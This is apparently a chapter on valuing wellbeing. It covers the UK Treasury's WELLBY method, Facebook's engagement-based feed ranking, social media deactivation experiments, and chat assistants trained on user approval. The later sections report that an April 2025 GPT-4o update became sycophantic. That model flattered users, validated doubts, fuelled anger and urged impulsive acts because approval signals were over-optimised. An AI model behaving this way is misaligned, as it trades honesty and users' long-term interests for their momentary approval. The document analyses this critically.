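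The same arithmetic can be applied to the Boston timetable. At $1.30 to the pound, a saving of $20 million is worth about 1,180 WELLBYs. Leaving aside the benefits to teenagers, the timetable would have lost more than it saved if it lowered the life satisfaction of one person per pupil, across 55,000 pupils, by just over 0.02 points. If the whole loss fell on one parent of each of 14,800 children, the threshold would be 0.08 points. These figures are only a rough guide because they apply a British price to American families.

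### Effects too small to see

Losses of this size are very hard to measure. If people's answers typically differ by 2 points, a council that surveyed all 10,000 users of its offices and 10,000 similar people elsewhere would have a margin of error of about 0.055 points. A measured fall of 0.05 points would be compatible with no harm or with a fall twice as large. Allowing for each person's earlier answers might narrow the margin by a fifth. Most councils could not afford even this survey, so their analysts would borrow an estimate from a study of a different service in another town.

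Defenders of the WELLBY can reply that an effect left out counts as zero, like the aims missing from Boston's timetable, and that zero is usually a worse guess than an uncertain estimate. The Green Book makes the same argument for pricing small risks of death. Departments also forecast traffic decades ahead, despite wide margins of error, rather than assuming there will be no traffic. This argument supports putting a range into the appraisal, but it doesn't justify a confident verdict when the range includes both a gain and a loss.

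### Is every point worth the same?

The Treasury gives a rise from 2 to 3 the same value as a rise from 8 to 9, so lifting 100 people by either step is worth £1.3 million. Research on rescaling leaves it uncertain whether the steps on the scale are equal. Even if they are, one may think that a miserable person's gain should come first. The Green Book's income weights favour poorer people, so they would not give priority to a rich widower who scores 2.

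The *Wellbeing discussion paper* accepts this as a weakness but defends the flat price as transparent and fair, because it doesn't vary with a person's income or starting point. The logarithmic formula would not give priority to the worst off either. Whatever people's starting scores, it counts a fall of 0.7 points for one person as a greater loss than a fall of 0.1 for each of seven people, and a gain of 0.7 for one person as a smaller benefit than a gain of 0.1 for each of seven. A department that wanted to favour the worst off could report their gains separately, or count those gains double and say so.

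An average fall of 0.05 points across 10,000 people can reflect a real harm, even if a change of 0.05 would be too small for anybody to notice. Survey respondents answer in whole numbers, so the average falls by 0.05 if 500 people each lose a full point and the rest do not change, and those 500 have a real grievance.

### Counting the same harm twice

Many effects on wellbeing already have a monetary value. If an analyst values the hours people spend on hold at £1 million and then adds the £6.5 million, the analyst counts the waiting twice, because it is one reason satisfaction fell. The savings can also be counted twice. If the council had already cut local taxes by £2 million before the survey, people's answers would reflect both the worse service and the lower bills.

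To avoid counting an effect twice, an analyst needs to know what a study held constant. Research on unemployment often compares people with the same income, so an analyst can add lost earnings to the loss of life satisfaction without overlap. If a study did not adjust for income, its estimate of the loss of satisfaction would already include part of the effect of lost pay.

### Longer lives and better lives

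Only the lower end of the WELLBY range is consistent with the QALY. At £13,000 a point, the seven points in a healthy year are worth £91,000, but the price of a QALY is £70,158. A department that uses both prices therefore treats a year of healthy life as worth about 5.4 points. It would rather raise six people's satisfaction by one point for a year than give someone an extra healthy year.

The two units can also give different values for curing the same illness. People who call their health very bad report an average life satisfaction of around 5, three points below that of healthy people. If a cure closed that gap, a year of its benefit would be worth £39,000 in WELLBYs. Assuming the cure also raised the patient's health score from 0.3 to 1, the same year would be worth about £49,000 in QALYs.

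If WELLBYs were used to value survival, a hospital that maximised them would save the more satisfied patient first. When a life satisfaction score of 1 is treated as equivalent to being dead, each extra year of life is worth seven WELLBYs for a person who scores 8 but only two for a person who scores 3. British appraisals avoid this by valuing risks to life at the same average price for everyone. That seems right, but it means life satisfaction cannot be the single measure for all public decisions that some economists have proposed.

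### When people say they would pay less

A loss of £6.5 million a year among 10,000 people is £650 each. The council could instead have tried to measure the same loss by asking them what they would pay to keep the offices. They might have said £60, and the closure would then have easily passed the cost-benefit test.

A low answer in a willingness-to-pay survey may mean only that the person has little money, or has never dealt with an automated line and cannot imagine it. Wellbeing valuation has an advantage here because it uses evidence of how people's lives went after a change, and does not ask them to predict the effect or put a price on it. It also does not draw their attention to the change, which can inflate answers in willingness-to-pay surveys.

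Some people also become less satisfied because of something they knowingly chose. A woman who moves back home to nurse her father may report a lower score every year until he dies and never wish she had stayed away. A desire theorist would treat her choice as better evidence than her score, and she probably would too. It is therefore more reasonable to trust willingness to pay when people know what they are choosing and can afford the alternatives, and the WELLBY when an organisation makes the choice for them, as the council did.

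### The rewritten Green Book

For years, critics complained that officials required proposals to reach a minimum *benefit-cost ratio*, which is total benefits divided by total costs. In HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), the government promised to state plainly that it did not endorse arbitrary thresholds. Under the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, analysts should not reject a proposal because its ratio is below a figure such as two. Even a proposal with a ratio below one can be good value if important benefits have no price. In HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, had said that such ratios must not be "a crude pass/fail test".

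One reason to distrust the benefit-cost ratio is that it depends on how the analyst classifies harms. Suppose a scheme costs £1 million, brings benefits of £10 million and does £6.5 million of harm to wellbeing. If the analyst counts the harm as a cost, the ratio is 10 ÷ 7.5, or 1.3. If she subtracts it from the benefits, the ratio is 3.5 ÷ 1, or 3.5. The net benefit is £2.5 million either way, but a department that requires a ratio of at least two would reject the scheme under the first method and pass it under the second.

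The Treasury asks for a balanced judgement rather than setting a threshold. This judgement also covers the scheme's objectives, unpriced effects, the public finances, risk, and who gains and who loses. Analysts set these out in a summary table, much like a dashboard for one decision. Ministers then do the weighing, and they could approve a favourite project despite poor figures. The requirement to scrutinise low ratios rigorously will restrain them only if somebody enforces it.

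The wellbeing guidance still applies. The February edition of *The Green Book* keeps the WELLBY and refers analysts to the 2021 guidance for its latest value. The update log on HM Treasury's web page for *The Green Book* (2013) describes the revision of 28 October 2026 only as a change to discounting, the practice of giving later costs and benefits less weight than earlier ones. The main discount rate fell from 3.5 to 3 per cent a year (University of York, 2026), and the government will review it every five years. The change followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which also recommended ending the separate rate of 1.5 per cent for effects on health.

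A lower discount rate gives more weight to lasting harms. Suppose a cheaper design for a housing estate saves £25 million immediately but reduces its residents' wellbeing by 100 WELLBYs a year for thirty years. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, the residents' loss is £23.9 million, which is less than the saving, so the analysis favours the cheaper design. At 3 per cent the loss is £25.5 million, and the analysis favours the more expensive one.

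## Facebook's news feed and the use of engagement as a sign of wellbeing

The WELLBY depends on asking people how their lives are going. Online platforms seldom ask, because they can more easily measure *engagement*, the recorded use of a product, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. Treating engagement as a sign of benefit relies on revealed preference, and it works as long as people use a service only when it does them good. In January 2018 Facebook changed which kinds of engagement its news feed rewarded, with the stated aim of improving users' wellbeing. Its own staff later warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place.

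### How a feed ranks posts

For each post that a user could see, a model predicts how likely she is to take each of several actions. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reaction) + *w*₃ × P(comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of action, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

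The example below uses three weights from Facebook's 2018 system, which were 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. (The probabilities and times are invented.)

| Post | Expected minutes | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new baby | 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1.40 |
| An article attacking a politician | 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 6% | 2.25 |
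| A cooking video | 3 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.26 |

A feed that ranked posts by expected minutes would put the video first. The 2018 weights put it last, but they put the article above the baby photo. If the feed doubles the points for interactions between friends, the baby photo scores 2.80 and ranks first. All three rankings use the same predictions. The score also doesn't depend on what a comment says, so an insult counts as much as a congratulation of the same length.

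Facebook's real system was more complicated and changed often. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that a comment counted for 15 to 30 points, depending on its length, and that an average post scored a few hundred points while some reached a billion.

### The research behind the 2018 change

A month before the change, company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) summarised the evidence on social media and wellbeing in *Hard Questions* and concluded that the effect depends on how people use it. In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger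 when they talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, drew on this research when he announced the change. He wrote that connecting with people we care about "can be good for our well-being", while passively reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good" (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2018). He told product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and to help people have more "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018) said the feed would be less about consuming media in isolation, and that the program would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher up. Axios (2018) reported that Facebook also stopped measuring success by time spent and turned to engagement, such as comments.

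The weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, according to a CNN story on KVIA's website.

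The formula rewarded much more than the research had found to be beneficial. The benefits came from exchanges with people one knows, especially close friends, but a post also earned points when strangers quarrelled in the comments under a news article. The formula also rewarded reshares, for which Ginsberg and Burke cited no evidence. Likes earned a post points too, although one study they cited found worse mental health among people who liked twice as many posts as average.

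Besides wellbeing, Facebook was motivated by a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017 and by staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, and an employee connected them in an internal training video by saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### What happened to the feed

Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. In the company's tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users considered content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen.

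Publishers and politicians had adapted to the new weights. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the site's harmless videos and articles on animals now struggled, while a post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many of them hostile. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Such adaptation is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A causal error made the problem worse, because provoking more comments does not create friendship, even though comments often accompany it.

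Newspapers gave particular attention to the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) revealed that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) explained that Facebook did this because choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger feeling. The Cato Institute objected that "love" earned the same five points and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so it promoted far more posts. That is a good reply to the claim that the formula mainly spread anger, but not to the complaint that it scored delight and fury the same way. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

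The ranking's contribution to the hostility is difficult to determine. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had an interest in blaming the formula, as did politicians who had chosen to be nasty. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* uses data from the tracking company NewsWhip to show that angry reactions dominated many news pages after the change, but it has no comparison group. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, though those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook's own tests are better evidence. The ranking program had been giving posts extra credit for the comments and shares it predicted further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for health and civic posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

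Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix to other subjects to reduce harm. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was a points-based measure of "meaningful social interactions" that Facebook had introduced a little over two years earlier to improve wellbeing.

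The company disputed this history. Its spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, thought people would find ways to exploit any optimisation. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, the chief executive denied putting profit before wellbeing and pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change knowing it would reduce time on Facebook. The internal figures support him on that point, but they also show that the company accepted a loss of time spent, which it thought was becoming less valuable, and protected daily use, which it considered vital.

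In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. But the retreat from passive viewing did not last. By October 2022 people spent more than half their time in the Facebook app watching videos, and Zuckerberg wanted to build a "discovery engine" for recommended content of all kinds, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022).

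### A model in which more use means less benefit

Platforms that sell attention profit from long visits, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that advertising is not the whole problem. Even a well-meaning platform can fail its users if it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

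Their model gives each user a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each item in the feed, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*, and otherwise has had enough for that visit. The impulsive side reaches for another item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side is finished. Items are worth *v* on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards. Each one also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a visit is

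1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first part covers the items the user wants and the second part covers the extra ones. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit is positive.

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more compulsive.

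| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| just under 0.833 | almost 15 | almost 0 |
| 0.85 | user stays away | 0 |

If a platform adjusted its content to lengthen visits, its performance would appear to keep improving until the user deleted her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

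Visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If *p* is zero and *q* rises to 0.933, the user again looks at 15 items, but her net benefit is 7.5. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the two cases apart.

Compulsive content may also be more valuable. If *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the user does best at *p* = 0.5, with 11 items and a benefit of 6. Up to that point, increasing engagement also helps the user. Beyond it, engagement keeps growing, to about 18.6 items, while the benefit falls to zero. Similarly, the reward models described earlier improved answers until developers optimised against them too hard.

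The model defines what is good for the user by the judgment of the user's reflective side, and somebody could reasonably disagree with that definition. A tired nurse may think she ought to stop watching silly videos and still enjoy the last ten. A hedonist would count that enjoyment as good for her, even though those videos have no value in the model.

If the model is roughly right, return visits are a better proxy for wellbeing than minutes spent, because a user's reflective side decides whether to come back. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2021), has said it wants an experience people will return to, rather than hours of scrolling. But people may also return because their friends are there and staying away is lonely, in which case return visits do not show that the platform has made them better off.

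### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated preferences in an audit of Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American users who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

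The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings usually vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. It also made them angrier, but slightly happier too.

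Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, people's stated preferences conflicted with their revealed ones.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, putting those they said they wanted at the top. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's considered choices can therefore be biased too. When tweets were rated equally, ranking the less hostile ones higher sharply reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. That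 adjustment combines what each user wants with a judgement about what is good for society.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured their reactions to single tweets. A 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a significant effect on X (formerly Twitter). Changing how much partisan hostility 1,256 people saw for ten days shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100. None of these experiments can show how people would behave if a platform changed everyone's feed and publishers adapted to it.

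### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can test directly whether a service benefits people by taking it away from some of them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked about 2,800 American users for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median was about $100. The researchers then randomly selected some of the people willing to leave for roughly that sum, and checked that they deactivated their accounts.

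Those who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their wellbeing index rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Many used Facebook less after the experiment ended, and the payment they wanted for a further break was 14 per cent lower, as Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports. At the median, it fell from $100 to $86. People had apparently overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, but they still wanted a substantial payment to leave again.

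In the January 2019 version, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) called such errors minor compared with the large benefit that Facebook provides. They changed their emphasis in the published version, which says that traditional measures may overstate the benefit, though both statements are consistent with a fall of 14 per cent.

The British Green Book's two methods of valuing wellbeing give opposite results here. If a rise of 0.09 standard deviations corresponds to 0.18 points of life satisfaction, four weeks without Facebook are worth about 0.014 WELLBYs, or £180, so the median user gains from leaving. Judged by the payment she would require to leave, she loses $100. The conversion to WELLBYs is rough, since the index also covered emotions and the effect might fade.

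A larger team that included Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow worked with Meta on a second experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group did so for only the first week. The researchers reported in 2025 that deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook gain appeared mainly among people over 35 and the Instagram gain mainly among women under 25, though these subgroup comparisons were exploratory.

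These effects are small, and they come from people who knew they had given something up and may have expected to feel better. Any experiment that takes away a familiar product has this weakness, including the later ones with AI assistants. Studies without random assignment have also found little. Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) notes that in surveys following people over time, social media use predicts only a small change in wellbeing. Most such studies rely on people's own estimates of how long they spend online. *Recommendations for researchers to more accurately measure time spent on Facebook* (Ernala, Burke and Ellison, 2020) describes these estimates as inaccurate and often skewed.

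As with the closure of the council's offices, a small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. The average gain would also be 0.060 standard deviations if six people in a hundred improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

A person who quits Facebook while her friends stay loses touch with them. The payment she would require to quit therefore reflects both the value she gets from using Facebook and the harm of being left out, which exists only because other people use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

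Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it. They then asked how much the students would want, or would pay, for everyone at their university to deactivate together. Real payments and deactivations depended on the answers, which gave students a reason to be truthful. In the 2023 version of the study, students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok on their own and $47 to deactivate Instagram. They would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate TikTok and $10 for everyone to deactivate Instagram.

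A student who uses Instagram along with everyone else is $10 worse off than she would be at a university without it. If she alone leaves, she loses another $47 and is $57 worse off. She therefore stays, and each student who stays increases what the others would lose by leaving. For TikTok, she is $28 worse off if she stays along with everyone else and $87 worse off if she alone leaves. A platform that recorded her daily visits, or an economist who asked only how much she would need to be paid to leave alone, would conclude that she benefits from the platform.

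This problem is more basic than the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the user gives in to impulses she would rather resist but at least stays away once visits do her more harm than good. The student in this experiment may have perfect self-control and still be right to log in every day, because her choice shows only which of the available options she prefers. A campus without Instagram is not one of them, just as a quiet street was not an option for the tenants.

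The result has limits. The participants were students, who may mind being left out more than older people do, and the averages don't show that many of them would want payment even if everyone left. A vote among users would also ignore shops that find customers on Instagram and relatives abroad who follow a student's photos. Four weeks is too short for students at a university to develop other ways of organising parties. But the finding shows that a high price for leaving is weak evidence that a platform makes its users better off.

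### Courts and product changes in 2026

American courts have begun to treat the pursuit of engagement as a possible source of liability. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The same month, a federal judge let 29 state attorneys general pursue claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Mion, *Judge lets states pursue claims that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

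Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory in August and agreed to change both products. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, and The Korea Times puts it at up to $18 billion. At the end of October, Meta also settled with the second of two teenagers whose cases were about to go to trial, leaving Snap, Snapchat's owner, as the only defendant. Thousands of similar cases are pending. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

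A verdict for the young woman is consistent with the small effects in the deactivation experiments, because a jury can decide that a company harmed one person without deciding whether its product lowers wellbeing on average. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses the company of putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety, but warns people who welcome the verdicts to consider what they are supporting.

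It is hard to find a remedy that removes the harmful use and leaves the rest. The teenagers in the October case blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that the effect of autoplay depends on what plays next, since it can carry someone through a lecture she wanted to finish or an hour of clips she will regret. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026) reported that in August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to stop under-18s from using Facebook and Instagram for more than 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Because the limit is based only on time, it would cut off a girl who spends four hours a day talking to her closest friends but not a boy who spends two hours a day on videos that make him miserable.

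## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Facebook inferred what people valued from their comments and reactions. Companies that build chat assistants can ask users more directly whether an answer was good, and train the assistant to give more answers like the ones users approve of. Approval is a reasonable guide to whether a recipe is clear or code runs, but a weaker guide to whether someone will be better off after a year of using the assistant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that its test users had liked.

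### How approval becomes an objective

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the score can come from a reward model, which developers can over-optimise, as described earlier.

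To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ))

matches their choices as closely as possible. Suppose a woman writes that she is about to leave her job to sell candles. One answer calls the plan brave, and the other asks how many months' rent she has saved. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, it ends up with a score about one point higher. The assistant can then practise on millions of prompts without anyone reading the results, and it will learn to call such plans brave.

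The raters may be right, since she may have already worked out the finances and need encouragement. But she will need a year to find out whether she can make a living from candles, and the raters give their score within a minute, so what happens in that year doesn't change it.

Users' approval also leaves out the interests of other people. A user who asks who was right in a quarrel with her sister can reward the answer that takes her side, but her sister can't rate it. Harm to the sister is an externality, and there is some evidence for it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Myra Cheng and others in which flattering assistants left people less inclined to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

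### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it sought the user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

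OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later it gave a more detailed account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

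An example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives the candid answer about the candle business 2 points and the flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1.5. If the thumbs signal has a share *s* of the total weight, the totals are

candid: 2(1 − *s*)
flattering: (1 − *s*) + 1.5*s*.

The flattering answer overtakes the candid one once *s* exceeds 0.4. Two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight away from the main signal would therefore pass if the company tested them one at a time, and fail together. (The scores are invented, and OpenAI gave no weights.)

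The tests before release missed the problem, partly because they relied on a similar kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it, but a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such a test even if its answers had not improved. The automated test results were also good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

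OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy, let more volunteers try new versions before release, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Its explanation is plausible and unusually frank, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered, and it had no evidence that memory generally increases sycophancy.

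User feedback also contributed to the correction, since OpenAI was monitoring it over the weekend before the withdrawal. People can enjoy a compliment and still object to an assistant that compliments everything. Ratings of individual answers capture the enjoyment, but developers would have to ask users about the assistant as a whole to learn of the objection.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

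In August 2025, OpenAI set out its broader goals in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, OpenAI said, ChatGPT should help them think it through without deciding for them.

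In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and argues that its interests match users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. Return visits are a better guide than long sessions, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggested. But a student who has mastered one topic and comes back for a harder one can produce the same visits and subscription payments as a student who can no longer start an essay alone.

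The August statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested something similar after a study published that March. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company shelved the idea until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

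OpenAI began publishing measurements in October. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million users. Because the condition is rare, even small detection errors could distort the estimate substantially. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1 per cent even if nobody were attached. The figure could also be too low if the detector misses people.

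The company reported that an automated grader found 97 per cent of the new GPT-5 model's answers in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance complied with company guidelines, up from 50 per cent for the version released in August. It also reported that clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the sensitive topics, the clinicians agreed with each other in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so even experts do not fully agree on what makes a good answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

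OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models, which gives it a check it lacked in April, one that doesn't depend on users' approval. However, the tests grade what the model writes, and a better answer may not make the reader feel better or ring a friend. A later safeguard lets ChatGPT use summaries to recognise dangers that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. Ordinary ratings would therefore have given the company little reason to add a feature that might matter a great deal to a few users.

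### Are heavy users lonelier because they use chatbots?

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab prompted the idea of break reminders. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything, while others received a daily prompt on either a personal subject, such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as the history of technology.

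People used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for each person's starting scores.

Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to chat. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may be lonelier by the fourth and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did not make him lonely. His loneliness score at the start of the study would not reflect the breakup. The average participant became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

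The randomised comparisons are more informative, though adjusting for usage time complicates them. For a given amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavy users. The expressive voice led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect and can make the groups less comparable. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so practical use is not necessarily safer.

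Other research has looked at *companions*, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who used the service for companionship reported lower wellbeing, whether the researchers identified them by their stated purpose, their descriptions or the chat histories that 237 of them shared. More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data, but not in the chat histories.

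People with fewer close friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so low wellbeing may have come first. A follow-up should help to establish the order. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 more wellbeing, so the implied loss is

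0.17 × 0.14 = 0.024 standard deviations.

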